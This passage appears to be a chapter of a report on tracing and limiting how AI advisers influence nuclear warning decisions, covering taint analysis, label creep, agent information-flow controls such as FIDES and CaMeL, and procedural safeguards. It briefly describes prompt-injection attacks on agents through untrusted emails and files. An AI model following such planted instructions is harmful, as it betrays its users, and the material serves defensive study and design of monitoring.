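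Finkbeiner and colleagues applied the method to a simplified system for reviewing conference papers, in which reviewers must not learn about papers where they have a conflict of interest. Their tool found that two committee members could conspire to leak a secret. For a suitable class of workflows, software can always determine whether a given number of causal people could cause a leak if everyone else is stubborn. If that number is unlimited, no procedure can always determine this.

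A warning conference has a limited number of participants, so the method could in principle show which of them might have received AI-derived information. The result would depend on how the participants are assumed to behave. If everyone is assumed to be stubborn, the AI has no influence through anyone, which is unrealistic because passing on information is an analyst's job. If everyone is assumed to be causal, the method would show many possible routes for information but not how often people use them. Designers could still use it to plan an independent check. They could list everyone who has seen the AI's output, assume that these people might tell anyone they are allowed to contact, and look for a qualified officer whom none of them can reach before he records his own judgement.

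## Taint analysis of advisory pipelines

To ensure that an AI system cannot have influenced a particular officer, designers must first know which files, screens and messages might contain something derived from its output. *Taint analysis* marks data from a chosen source and follows the mark through a system to find everything the source could have affected. Engineers mostly use it to trace leaked secrets and malicious input, but it can also trace the output of an honest AI adviser. Unless designers limit how the marks spread, nearly everything ends up marked.

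### Sources, sinks and labels

The analysis marks data from a *source*, such as the output of an imagery model, and tracks whether the mark reaches a *sink*, an important output such as the alert level on a commander's screen. *Propagation rules* determine which operations pass the mark on.

Denning (1976) set out the standard rules in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She labeled every stored item with a level of secrecy or a category such as medical or financial. She arranged the labels in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a *join* (the smallest label that covers both) and a *meet* (the largest label that both cover).

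To trace advice, engineers can use the set of AI systems that may have contributed to an item. An imagery model I and a language model L give four possible labels: { }, {I}, {L} and {I, L}. The join is the union of two sets, so an item *b* computed from inputs *a*₁ to *a*ₙ receives

label(*b*) = label(*a*₁) ∪ label(*a*₂) ∪ … ∪ label(*a*ₙ).

The same rule applies at every later step, so a mark survives any number of copies and calculations. An item loses its mark only if clean data replaces its contents or someone deliberately removes the mark.

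### Flows without copying

Denning distinguished two kinds of flow. In an *explicit flow*, a program transfers data directly:

```
assessment := model_line
```

In an *implicit flow*, the data only decides whether something happens:

```
if model_score > 60 then alert := true
```

The alert contains no part of the score, but it reveals that the score was above 60. If the alert was off beforehand and stays off, it reveals that the score was 60 or lower. To catch such flows, the rule must add the label of the condition:

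label(*b*) = label(inputs) ∪ label(condition).

This still fails if the software updates labels only when an assignment runs. Denning showed why with a four-line program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton. With the names changed to suit a warning centre, it becomes:

```
alert := false
stand_down := false
if model_flags_threat then alert := true
if not alert then stand_down := true
```

| | Model flags a threat | Model flags nothing |
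|---|---|---|
| `alert` | True, marked | False, unmarked |
| `stand_down` | False, unmarked | True, unmarked |

The order to stand down depends entirely on the model, but the analysis never marks it as tainted. When the model flags nothing, the third line assigns nothing, so the alert stays unmarked and the fourth line treats it as clean.

Denning proposed having a compiler inspect the program before it runs. The compiler detects that the third line might change the alert, and adds an instruction that marks the alert whether or not it does. Fenton proposed restoring anything marked inside a branch to its earlier value when the branch ends. That protects a secret, but here it would switch off the alert before anyone saw it.

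### A warning pipeline in seven steps

In an invented pipeline for the crisis over nine missile launchers, engineers want to trace the imagery model's line, "consistent with dispersal before launch".

| Step | What the software uses | Output | Marked by explicit flows | Marked if implicit flows count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Radar tracking | Radar readings | Track | No | No |
| 2. Imagery model | Photographs | Line about the launchers | Yes | Yes |
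| 3. Database update | The model's line | Garrison record | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Report selection | Forty human-written reports, with the garrison record deciding which to keep | Eight reports | No | Yes |
| 5. Summary by a language model | The eight reports | Summary | No | Yes |
| 6. Alert rule | The track, with the garrison record deciding the threshold | Alert level | No | Yes |
| 7. Slide preparation | Summary and alert level | Briefing slide | No | Yes |

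Tracking only explicit flows marks two of the seven outputs as tainted. An investigator who relied on those flows alone would conclude that the imagery model had not influenced the slide, even though a different line from the model could have changed both the summary and the alert level. Tracking implicit flows as well marks six of the seven outputs.

Suppose that on the second night the radar software adjusts its sensitivity to the previous night's alert level. The alert level is marked, so the new track is marked too. The track was the last clean output, so all seven outputs are now marked. Security researchers call this spread *label creep*. Every mark is correct under the rules, but the marks no longer help anyone tell the outputs apart.

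Volume alone can cause label creep. If a share *p* of documents carries a mark and a summary draws on *n* of them, chosen independently, the chance that the summary is marked is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of documents are marked and each summary draws on 20 documents, a summary has a 64% chance of including at least one marked document. A weekly report that combines ten such summaries would be marked more than 99.9% of the time.

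The table also shows where to intervene. If step 4 selected reports by a fixed rule, such as taking every report on a nuclear site, the selection and the summary would be clean. If the alert rule also did not use the garrison record, the alert level and the slide would be clean too, leaving two marked outputs. The commander would then learn nothing from the imagery model unless designers put its line in a separate, labelled box on the slide.

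Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far redesign can reduce label creep. They simulated groups of AI agents that shared more than 9,000 randomly generated tasks, without running any language model. Once an agent received marked information, all its later operations carried the mark. They used the share of marked operations as a stand-in for lost usefulness, since a security policy might block those operations.

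Routing information through intermediaries made the creep worse. In tasks of 20 operations, four of which introduced a mark, a central coordinator raised the marked share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. A hierarchy, which resembles a military staff, raised it by about 4 points. Splitting the work among more agents helped because each agent held less in memory. But if every agent can contact every other, going from five agents to 20 raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement could reliably prevent the loss, and concluded that systems also need safe ways to remove marks.

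### Labels through a language model

Engineers can see which inputs an operation uses in an ordinary program, but a language model processes all its text together, so they cannot tell which sentence led to which part of the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, lists separating these influences as an open research challenge.

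The cautious solution is to give a model's output the labels of everything the model read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used this rule in FIDES, a Microsoft system that controls what an AI agent may do. If the agent reads an untrusted email, FIDES marks its whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as payments.

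To limit label creep, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a question about it. Designers can restrict that answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. With the checks on, no attack succeeded after the researchers corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged. However, the checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when not under attack.

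| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

FIDES recovered only part of the loss. With o1, a stronger model, its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points, and current models may do better still. But many failures were by design. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. People also read advice to decide what to do next, so a rule that stops untrusted text from affecting actions would block much of what makes an adviser useful.

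FIDES also guarantees protection only against explicit flows, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered full protection too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

Permissive rules keep only the labels of inputs that appear to matter. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies the influential inputs, discards the rest and has the model answer again. The new answer is about as useful and can carry fewer labels, because the model wrote it without reading the discarded text. But the choice of what to discard still depended on all the inputs, which is an implicit flow.

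*GIF* (2026) proposes a graded measure. It slightly alters the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how much the output probabilities change. A large change indicates a strong flow. This could help staff identify which three of forty sources matter most. But if two passages make the same claim, altering either one might change little. A rule that drops weak flows could then remove both passages' marks even though the claim decided the answer.

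### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the planning model away from the documents. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, this model reads only the user's request and writes the required steps as a short program. Ordinary software then runs the program, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and the software checks that record against a policy before each tool call.

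In the launcher crisis, the plan might be to fetch the model's line and the photographs and put both on a slide. A mistaken line would change the words on the slide, but the software would still fetch the photographs, so a mistake in one source would not determine which other evidence the staff sees.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a stricter system that also fixes the plan in advance, but tracks the conditions that control each step and keeps labels on results saved for later requests. Switching on the label checks reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version where agents reused earlier results, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Completion fell mainly because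 many legitimate tasks needed outside information to guide a trusted action.

Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's protection depends on people writing a correct policy for each tool. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, put the policy into the programming language instead. Their agent writes a program, and if the program breaks the policy, a checker rejects it before it runs. In one example, every entry in a bibliography must come from a chosen database, and the agent cannot create its own. Zhou and colleagues report that their agent completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

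A warning centre could use the same technique to prove that every figure on a slide came from the sensor feed. The agent could still select the most alarming figures, because this check covers only where the data came from.

### Tracing meaning after the event

Paraphrasing defeats a tool that searches for copied words. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint to recover such flows from an agent's log after it has finished. The tool works in stages:

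1. It records which outside material entered the agent's working text, and keeps that record when the agent saves a note and retrieves it days later.
2. When the agent takes a sensitive action, the tool looks for traces of that material in the action. It checks for a planted marker, shared wording and similar meaning, both in the whole document and in smaller pieces.
3. If it finds no trace, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action had the material been neutral.

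The last stage tests for influence in the strict sense, but its result is a model's prediction, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues created TaintBench, which contains 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Outside material affects the sensitive action in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. The baseline, FIDES, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is little better than guessing.

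The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two tools. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the flows their tool was built to find, whereas FIDES was built to block actions. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, perhaps because it fitted them poorly. On two older benchmarks of unsafe actions, the tools scored almost the same.

NeuroTaint doesn't block anything, so the agent completes as many tasks as it would without it. The audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of work, plus an extra language model query when the text shows no trace. Staff would have to run the audit before the briefing, because it can't help a commander who has already acted.

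False alarms would be a greater problem in a crisis. Most of the 16 false alarms occurred when the output covered the same topic as the source or repeated general knowledge, and in the launcher crisis nearly every document is about the same nine launchers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 briefing lines derive from an AI system. Even at the benchmark's rates, NeuroTaint would flag about 47 of them and 76 (8%) of the other 950, so only 38% of its flags would be correct.

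### An honest but mistaken adviser

Developers built these tools mainly to stop outsiders from planting instructions in material that an agent reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that its security requirements apply equally to a model's own errors. This is true of the tracking, since a label follows data whether its author was malicious or wrong. But the choice of sources and the response to a label both have to change.

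FIDES treats the model itself as trusted. A model that read only reliable photographs would therefore produce an output labelled as trusted, even if it had mistaken an exercise for a dispersal. To trace advice, each model has to add its own mark:

label(output) = label(inputs) ∪ {model}.

In the seven-step pipeline, the summary and the slide would then carry a mark from the language model in step 5, even after the redesign that removed the imagery model's influence. A mark for each model would be useful, because the imagery model might have misread a photograph and the language model might have dropped a qualifier.

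Restricting a model to a yes-or-no answer also protects less against accidental errors than against planted instructions. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept such an answer from untrusted text, because one bit is too short to carry an instruction. But a model asked whether an attack is under way can still give the wrong answer in one bit.

An attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well these systems would handle mistaken advice. A more relevant test would give staff correct and incorrect advice, then count how often the right mark reached the reader and how often it led someone to check. Blocking is appropriate for a planted instruction, but blocking every marked item would also remove accurate warnings. For most advisory uses, the software should let the item through and show the mark next to it.

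Honest errors may be easier to trace than planted instructions in one respect, because nobody tries to hide them. But they can come from the sensor or database that everyone trusts most, while an outsider who plants an instruction usually has to use material that designers already distrust.

### Proof of a clean path

If the rules cover every program and both kinds of flow, taint analysis can produce a complete list of the software paths from an AI system to a decision-maker's screen. The list may include paths that never affect the result. Suppose the radar track in the seven-step pipeline is strong enough to raise the alert at any threshold. The imagery model's line then does not affect the alert level, but the analysis still marks the level as tainted.

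A missing mark is much stronger evidence than a mark. The radar track on the first night has no mark, so under the assumptions of the analysis, no output from the imagery model could have changed it. A commander can therefore use the track as independent evidence when deciding whether to believe the model. Finding unmarked displays before a crisis may be the most valuable use of the method.

The proof requires checking programs before they run, as Denning's compiler does, because a log of one night shows only the branches that the software took. Such checks are hard to apply to agents that write new programs as they work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proposes a formal language that tracks these programs as they run, including their control flow. It guarantees a probabilistic form of noninterference, because a language model's answers vary. The guarantee does not cover what people learn when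 a program never finishes, so a commander could still infer something from a stalled adviser.

Denning also warned that a hardware fault can make a certified program insecure. The false warnings of June 1980 came from a faulty circuit, so an analysis of NORAD's programs would have found no path by which 2s could enter the messages.

### Speech, memory and judgement

Software marks stop at a person. To continue the analysis, engineers could assume that an analyst passes on everything she has read, so that everything she writes carries all those marks. This leads to label creep within weeks. If 1% of documents carry a mark and she reads 40 per shift, the chance that she sees none in 20 shifts is

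0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%.

She would also pass her marks to everyone she spoke to. After one conference call, all the participants would carry the same marks, and so would anything they later wrote.

A narrower rule could mark an assessment only with the items the analyst opened while preparing it. Software could list these items automatically, and a reviewer could use the list to ask the analyst about specific documents. The list would omit a summary she remembered from last week or a remark she heard in the corridor.

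Like a provenance link, the list would not show whether what she read had influenced her. A reviewer could ask her, but she might not know, just as most participants in the experiments with biased autocomplete suggestions did not.

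## Measuring and limiting influence on a human decision

A taint mark shows that an AI output could have affected a decision, but not how much it did. *Quantitative information flow*, a branch of computer security, tries to measure how much. It starts from a long-standing criticism, restated in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), that noninterference may be too strict because it lets no information through. A staff that wants AI advice has to let some information through, so it needs a way to measure the advice's influence.

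### Counting influence in bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. For AI advice *A* and a decision *D*, it is

I(*A*; *D*) = H(*D*) − H(*D* | *A*),

where H(*D*) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the advice, and H(*D* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the answer is "yes" with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

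H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is one half. A yes-or-no decision therefore never contains more than one bit of information, however much analysis lies behind it, and one bit of advice can determine it. If an AI system recommends attacking half the time and the commander always agrees, the system supplies that whole bit.

Suppose instead that the commander follows the same advice 90% of the time. The uncertainty left is H(0.1) ≈ 0.47, so the advice carries

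1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit.

In a third case, the AI's advice is "attack" only 1% of the time, and the commander always follows it. The advice carries H(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bit. This is less than a sixth of the influence measured in the second case, yet the advice determines every decision, including those where it is "attack". The average is low because the usual message, "no attack", is expected.

One remedy is to measure single decisions. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines *contamination* as the information about untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs, both for one run of a program and for the average run. In the third case, an "attack" decision carries log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits and a "no attack" decision carries about 0.01 bits. The first figure can exceed one bit because it measures how unexpected that decision was.

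Another remedy is to measure *channel capacity*, the largest average flow that any mix of advice could produce. In the third case the capacity is a full bit, because the AI would still control the decision completely if it said "attack" half the time.

| Advice | Average flow | Capacity | Most for a single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack" half the time, always followed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
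| "Attack" half the time, followed 90% of the time | 0.53 bit | 0.53 bit | 0.85 bit |
| "Attack" 1% of the time, always followed | 0.08 bit | 1 bit | 6.64 bits |

The last column uses *pointwise maximal leakage*, a worst-case measure for each possible decision *d*:

log₂ [largest P(*d* | *a*) for any advice *a* / P(*d*)].

Privacy researchers developed pointwise maximal leakage because an earlier worst-case measure, maximal leakage, still averaged over outcomes (*Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, 2022). According to *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026), such averages can severely underestimate the risk when some outputs are rare but revealing. Anyone measuring an adviser's influence faces the same problem with a rare "attack" message.

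Averages can also hide the situations in which advice matters. *NIFuzz* (2025) describes a small program with a capacity of 2 bits but an average flow of 0.5 bit, because the flow depends on the program's ordinary input. For a warning staff, the ordinary input is the situation they are assessing. If the AI determines the decision only when the radar track is ambiguous, which happens 1% of the time, its average flow is at most 0.01 bit.

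None of these figures gives a safe limit for a launch decision. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* proves that, in one class of systems, the total flow grows either linearly or logarithmically with the number of exchanges, and it treats logarithmic growth as safe. That makes sense for a long secret, which a spy would need many bits to reconstruct, but a single bit is enough to determine a yes-or-no decision to launch.

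Capacity, by contrast, overstates the AI's influence, because it assumes that the commander would keep following the AI whatever it said and however often. A real commander would soon stop believing a system that reported an attack every other day.

### When the measure mistakes agreement for influence

Suppose the AI and the commander read the same radar screen and always reach the same conclusion, but the commander never sees the AI's advice. If half the readings suggest an attack, the mutual information between the advice and the commander's decision is one bit, even though the AI had no influence.

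Clarkson and Schneider avoid this by holding the trusted inputs fixed. With *S* for the radar readings, they would calculate I(*A*; *D* | *S*), which is zero here. But the formula fails when the readings fully determine the adviser's output. If a model always gives the same advice for the same radar track, its advice cannot vary once the track is fixed, so the result is again zero, even if the commander reads only that advice and always obeys it.

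This is not a problem in Clarkson and Schneider's setting, where an attacker chooses the untrusted input. But an honest AI adviser bases its output on the same sensor readings that everyone else uses, so even complete records of past decisions may not reveal its influence. To measure that influence, someone has to change the adviser's output while keeping the readings the same.

### Replaying a crisis with different advice

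Engineers can measure exactly how a change in wording affects the software part of a system. They restore the software's earlier state, replace "consistent with dispersal before launch" with "consistent with a scheduled exercise", and run it again. People remember the first run, so to measure the effect on them, researchers have to give each version to a different staff and assign the versions at random.

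The choice of replacement affects what the test measures. Changing one line isolates the effect of its content. Removing the AI also removes the time it saved and the reports it found, so comparing staffs with and without AI measures the effect of the whole tool.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes one attempt at a replay, a workshop by the European Leadership Network. Each group went through the same simulated crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions, and the third also included warnings about points where bias might enter.

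This design could not isolate the effect of AI advice. Every group completed the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain a change between rounds, and the second round introduced several technologies at once. Pogrebna and Paul report no numerical results, but they do report that groups welcomed AI output that fitted their expectations and tended to sideline output that did not. If this is common, the same line of AI output could strongly affect one staff and barely affect another, so testers should record each staff's view before the test.

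In many experiments, people give an answer, see advice and can then change their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common measure, the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer already agrees with the advice. If the two agree in 80% of trials, researchers can use only the other 20% to measure reliance.

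### How many exercises a test needs

To compare two groups of staffs, testers can estimate the number needed in each group as

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of a strike under the two versions. The number 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of finding one that does not exist.

| Strikes with the first version | Strikes with the second version | Staffs needed in each group |
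|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | about 420 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The first row matches the launcher crisis, so a hundred repeats of each run would have been too few to show its three-point difference reliably. The second row requires 4,600 exercises in total, which would take more than 18 years at 250 a year. *The Prompt War* (2025) makes the general point that war games combining people and AI cannot be run often enough to isolate what causes the results. Researchers can question a language model thousands of times, but that measures only the model's advice, not the commander's response.

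Researchers cannot use real crises to measure an AI's influence on nuclear decisions. There are far too few crises, no two are alike, and no government would choose at random which president receives an AI's assessment. No one can rerun a crisis to see what the same president would have done without the assessment. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, before such advice existed, so even perfect records would contain no strike that AI advice could have influenced.

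The effect of a message that the AI rarely produces is much easier to test than an effect that rarely occurs, because testers can supply the message themselves. If the AI says "attack" in 1% of cases, a hundred ordinary exercises have only a 63% chance of including at least one such message. Testers can instead show the message to ten staffs and withhold it from ten others. If the message had no effect, the chance that all ten staffs in the first group would order a strike and none in the second would, given ten strike orders in total, is about 1 in 185,000. Testers need large samples only when the message changes few decisions.

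Testers can also measure something that varies more often than launch decisions, such as the staff's estimate of the chance of attack. If estimates typically differ by 20 percentage points between staffs, about 250 staffs per group would be enough to detect an average shift of five points. But the test would not show whether a five-point shift would change a president's decision.

### Effects along a single path

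Advice can reach a commander by several routes at once. In the launcher crisis, suppose the imagery model's line goes into a written summary and also into a database that the planning software uses. Engineers could test the routes separately by sending "dispersal" down one and "exercise" down the other. The results might look like this:

| Summary | Database | Probability of a strike |
|---|---|---|
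| Exercise | Exercise | 1% |
| Dispersal | Exercise | 3% |
| Exercise | Dispersal | 2% |
| Dispersal | Dispersal | 10% |

The summary alone adds two percentage points and the database alone adds one, but together they add nine. The other six arise because the commander treats the two sources as confirming each other, although both depend on the same model.

A *path-specific effect* is the change caused by altering the output on one route while the others stay fixed. As the table shows, its size depends on what the other routes carry. Changing the summary from "exercise" to "dispersal" adds two points if the database says "exercise" and eight if the database says "dispersal". An engineer who tested only the first case would badly underestimate the value of blocking the summary.

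The test works where software controls both routes. It fails if one analyst both writes the summary and updates the database, because she would have to believe one version for the first task and the other for the second. Testers could give the tasks to two analysts, but then they would be studying a different organisation. With one analyst, they can measure only the combined effect of everything that passes through her.

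### Assessing the crisis without AI

The most direct way to limit AI influence is to get a second assessment from people who have not seen the AI's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides the best evidence for keeping the judgements separate. In its procedure, a person and an AI system decide independently, and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, except when human accuracy was no better than a coin toss.

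A simplified calculation shows where the gain can come from. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 68% of cases, both are wrong in 3%, and they disagree in the remaining 29%. If an independent tiebreaker is right 80% of the time, the overall accuracy is

0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80 ≈ 91%.

*Beyond AI advice* found that ordinary advice does worse because people cannot distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice well enough and follow advice too little overall. The procedure therefore used correct AI decisions more often than people who received correct advice did. It improves the use of AI but does not necessarily reduce AI influence.

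A nuclear staff would gain less from making separate assessments with and without AI if both relied on the same wrong database entry. The people working without AI would need original readings and reports, not machine-written summaries. Label creep makes such material hard to find after a few weeks, so the staff would have to set it aside in advance. Like dual phenomenology, this arrangement protects only against errors in parts of the system that the two assessments do not share.

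Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, proposes similar safeguards. He says officials should always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and warning systems should keep working without AI. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, which would need fewer people but would not provide an AI-free judgement. The proposals are sensible, but he does not test them.

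The main drawbacks are the extra people and time required. In the example, the staff needs a tiebreaker in 29% of cases. Two teams working side by side in peacetime could easily manage that, but a president with ten minutes could not wait for a third team to study the evidence from the beginning.

### Recording a judgement first

A cheaper arrangement takes two judgments from the same person, one before she sees the AI's output and one after. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that an accountant record a conclusion, the main evidence and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the software reveals the AI's output. An analyst in a warning centre could do the same. Comparing that record with her final judgment would show how far she moved, which researchers also need to know to calculate the weight of advice.

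An early record may or may not improve her final judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* calls it an open question whether such a record reduces harmful reliance or merely makes people stick to a wrong first answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers limited evidence for the second possibility. Across 206 trials in which 27 people first gave an answer that differed from the AI's, higher initial confidence was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The odds ratio was 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance of adoption to about 37%. The analysis adjusted for whether the AI was correct, so the result can't be explained only by confident people spotting bad advice. But the researchers did not assign people their confidence or compare them with a group that saw the advice first.

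In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, AI summaries had more influence when participants read them first, which is a stronger reason to control the order. Negative summaries also influenced participants more than positive ones. If the same is true of warnings, an alarming summary would be especially influential when read first.

People can still follow bad advice after making their own judgment. In the aircraft experiments, participants answered before seeing a recommendation, but Kahn and colleagues found that some then changed their answer to match a wrong recommendation. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether answering first helped.

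The form should also let the analyst record that she does not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy made them seek advice less and answer more accurately, but did not remove the effect. In a warning centre, an analyst's doubt may be the reason to wait for data from another sensor. Recording that doubt before the AI answers would preserve evidence of it even if she later changed her mind.

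Recording a conclusion and a confidence level might take one or two minutes. That hardly matters for a daily assessment, but it would use 10 to 20 percent of the time available for a ten-minute decision. In a fast crisis, the record would have to be as short as a single probability.

### Marks and restricted formats

A label showing that an AI contributed to an assessment takes only a few seconds to read, but its effect on judgement is less certain, because people can distrust a source and still follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. A label could therefore change what an officer thinks of an assessment without changing the officer's decision.

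Marks can also discourage people from relying on AI when it would help. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) compared workers whose reliance on AI was visible to a personnel evaluator with workers whose reliance was hidden. The first group relied on AI less, and matching its level of reliance required overruling 14% of the recommendations that the second group had accepted. An analyst who expects colleagues to think less of marked work might avoid a good tool, or use it and leave out the mark.

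Restricting the format of an AI's advice limits what it can communicate, but not necessarily its influence. A system that can answer only "attack" or "no attack" conveys at most one bit, which is enough to settle the decision. It would be more useful to let the system report only observations, such as "nine launchers have left and fuel trucks went with them". The analyst would still have to judge what the movement meant, though the system could influence her through its choice of observations.

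Designers could also cap how far the AI can move an estimate. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that accepts data from untrusted sensors as long as they cannot corrupt the result too much. If the AI may change a human estimate by at most five points, it cannot raise an estimate of 20% above 25%. But the AI can still change the decision when the human estimate is near the threshold for action. If commanders raise the alert at 50% and the human estimate is 47%, the AI can move the estimate to 52% and cause them to raise the alert.

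Experiments give limited support for restricting the format of AI advice. In the persuasion study, limiting a model to human length and speed removed its advantage over coached debaters. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied the detail of the AI's advice and the explanations that came with it. The formats changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

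The AI in that experiment was right 75% of the time. Across the formats, each percentage point by which people followed correct advice more often came with about 0.88 points less overriding of wrong advice. The combined effect on accuracy was

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88 ≈ +0.53 points.

Greater reliance helped because the AI was usually right. With an AI that was right 40% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy by about 0.13 points. A format that makes officers more willing to accept advice could therefore improve routine tracking but make rare attack alarms more dangerous, because most of those alarms are false.

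### Required dissent and slower procedures

A staff could require one officer to argue against every AI-supported assessment. Voluntary objections may not be enough. Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop said that once a group had formed a provisional view, reopening it was difficult and socially risky, and that people who spoke with confidence gained authority. They wanted a process that allowed for doubt. Their accounts support the reasoning behind required dissent but do not measure its effect.

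When an officer is appointed to object to every assessment, the objection alone doesn't tell the commander which assessments are wrong. It becomes useful when it names something the staff can check, such as whether the garrison's support vehicles have left. The commander also has to give those facts as much attention as the original assessment. This procedure adds a few minutes to each assessment and causes some hesitation over sound ones.

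Slower procedures give people time for the checks that other limits require. They could include a minimum interval between an AI's warning and a change in alert level, or a second meeting before any strike. Higgins argues that AI should create time for better decisions instead of speeding them up, and notes that a launch-on-warning policy may leave less than 20 minutes to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a workshop report, adds that governments can create decision time without AI, for example by changing doctrine.

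A delay clearly helps if new evidence will arrive during it. Suppose an attack alarm has a 10% chance of being right, and a radar will report in three minutes. If the radar detects 90% of real missiles and rarely gives a false report, a report of no missiles would lower that chance to about 1%. Waiting three minutes with no new source would only let people think again about the same alarm.

Delay is most dangerous for a state that plans to launch its land-based missiles on warning, since it could lose them by waiting. During a slow crisis, a day's delay might do little harm, but it could prevent a useful precaution such as moving bombers away from an exposed base.

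### The case against limiting AI

Opponents of limits point to the biases of the people who would decide without AI. Pogrebna and Paul list seven biases that workshop participants considered especially relevant to nuclear decisions, including overconfidence, worst-case thinking and the assumption that an adversary always acts in bad faith. Several appeared in discussion before the simulation began. Many participants assumed that conciliatory signals would be deceptive, and many saw their own state's nuclear posture as defensive but doubted that the other side's was.

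If a commander already expects an attack, removing a model's assessment that the activity is probably an exercise leaves that expectation unopposed. Material prepared without AI has its own influences, such as a senior officer's opinion, an old database entry or an analyst's wish to please headquarters. RYAN's officers, for example, sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought AI could reduce human bias by offering a more balanced analysis.

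The second argument is that a limit can block good advice. Measures of influence count accurate and inaccurate advice alike, so a perfect adviser that everyone followed would score as high as a dangerous one. Clarkson and Schneider offer a second measure, *suppression*, for correct information that fails to reach the output. Showing an AI's line beside a human assessment contaminates a slide but suppresses no information. An uncontaminated slide may still mislead the president if it omits a correct AI warning.

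Suppose a staff working alone misjudges 100 of 1,000 ambiguous warnings. With AI advice, it corrects 60 of those errors but makes 20 new ones, leaving 60. A limit that halves all AI influence would preserve 30 corrections and allow 10 new errors, so the staff would misjudge

100 − 30 + 10 = 80 warnings.

The limit halved the harm caused by AI but added 20 errors overall. A more selective limit that preserved 48 corrections and allowed only four new errors would leave 56 errors, slightly fewer than unrestricted advice. Lost corrections seem to be a practical concern, because some Israeli soldiers distrusted a targeting system and *Beyond AI advice* found that people use correct advice too little.

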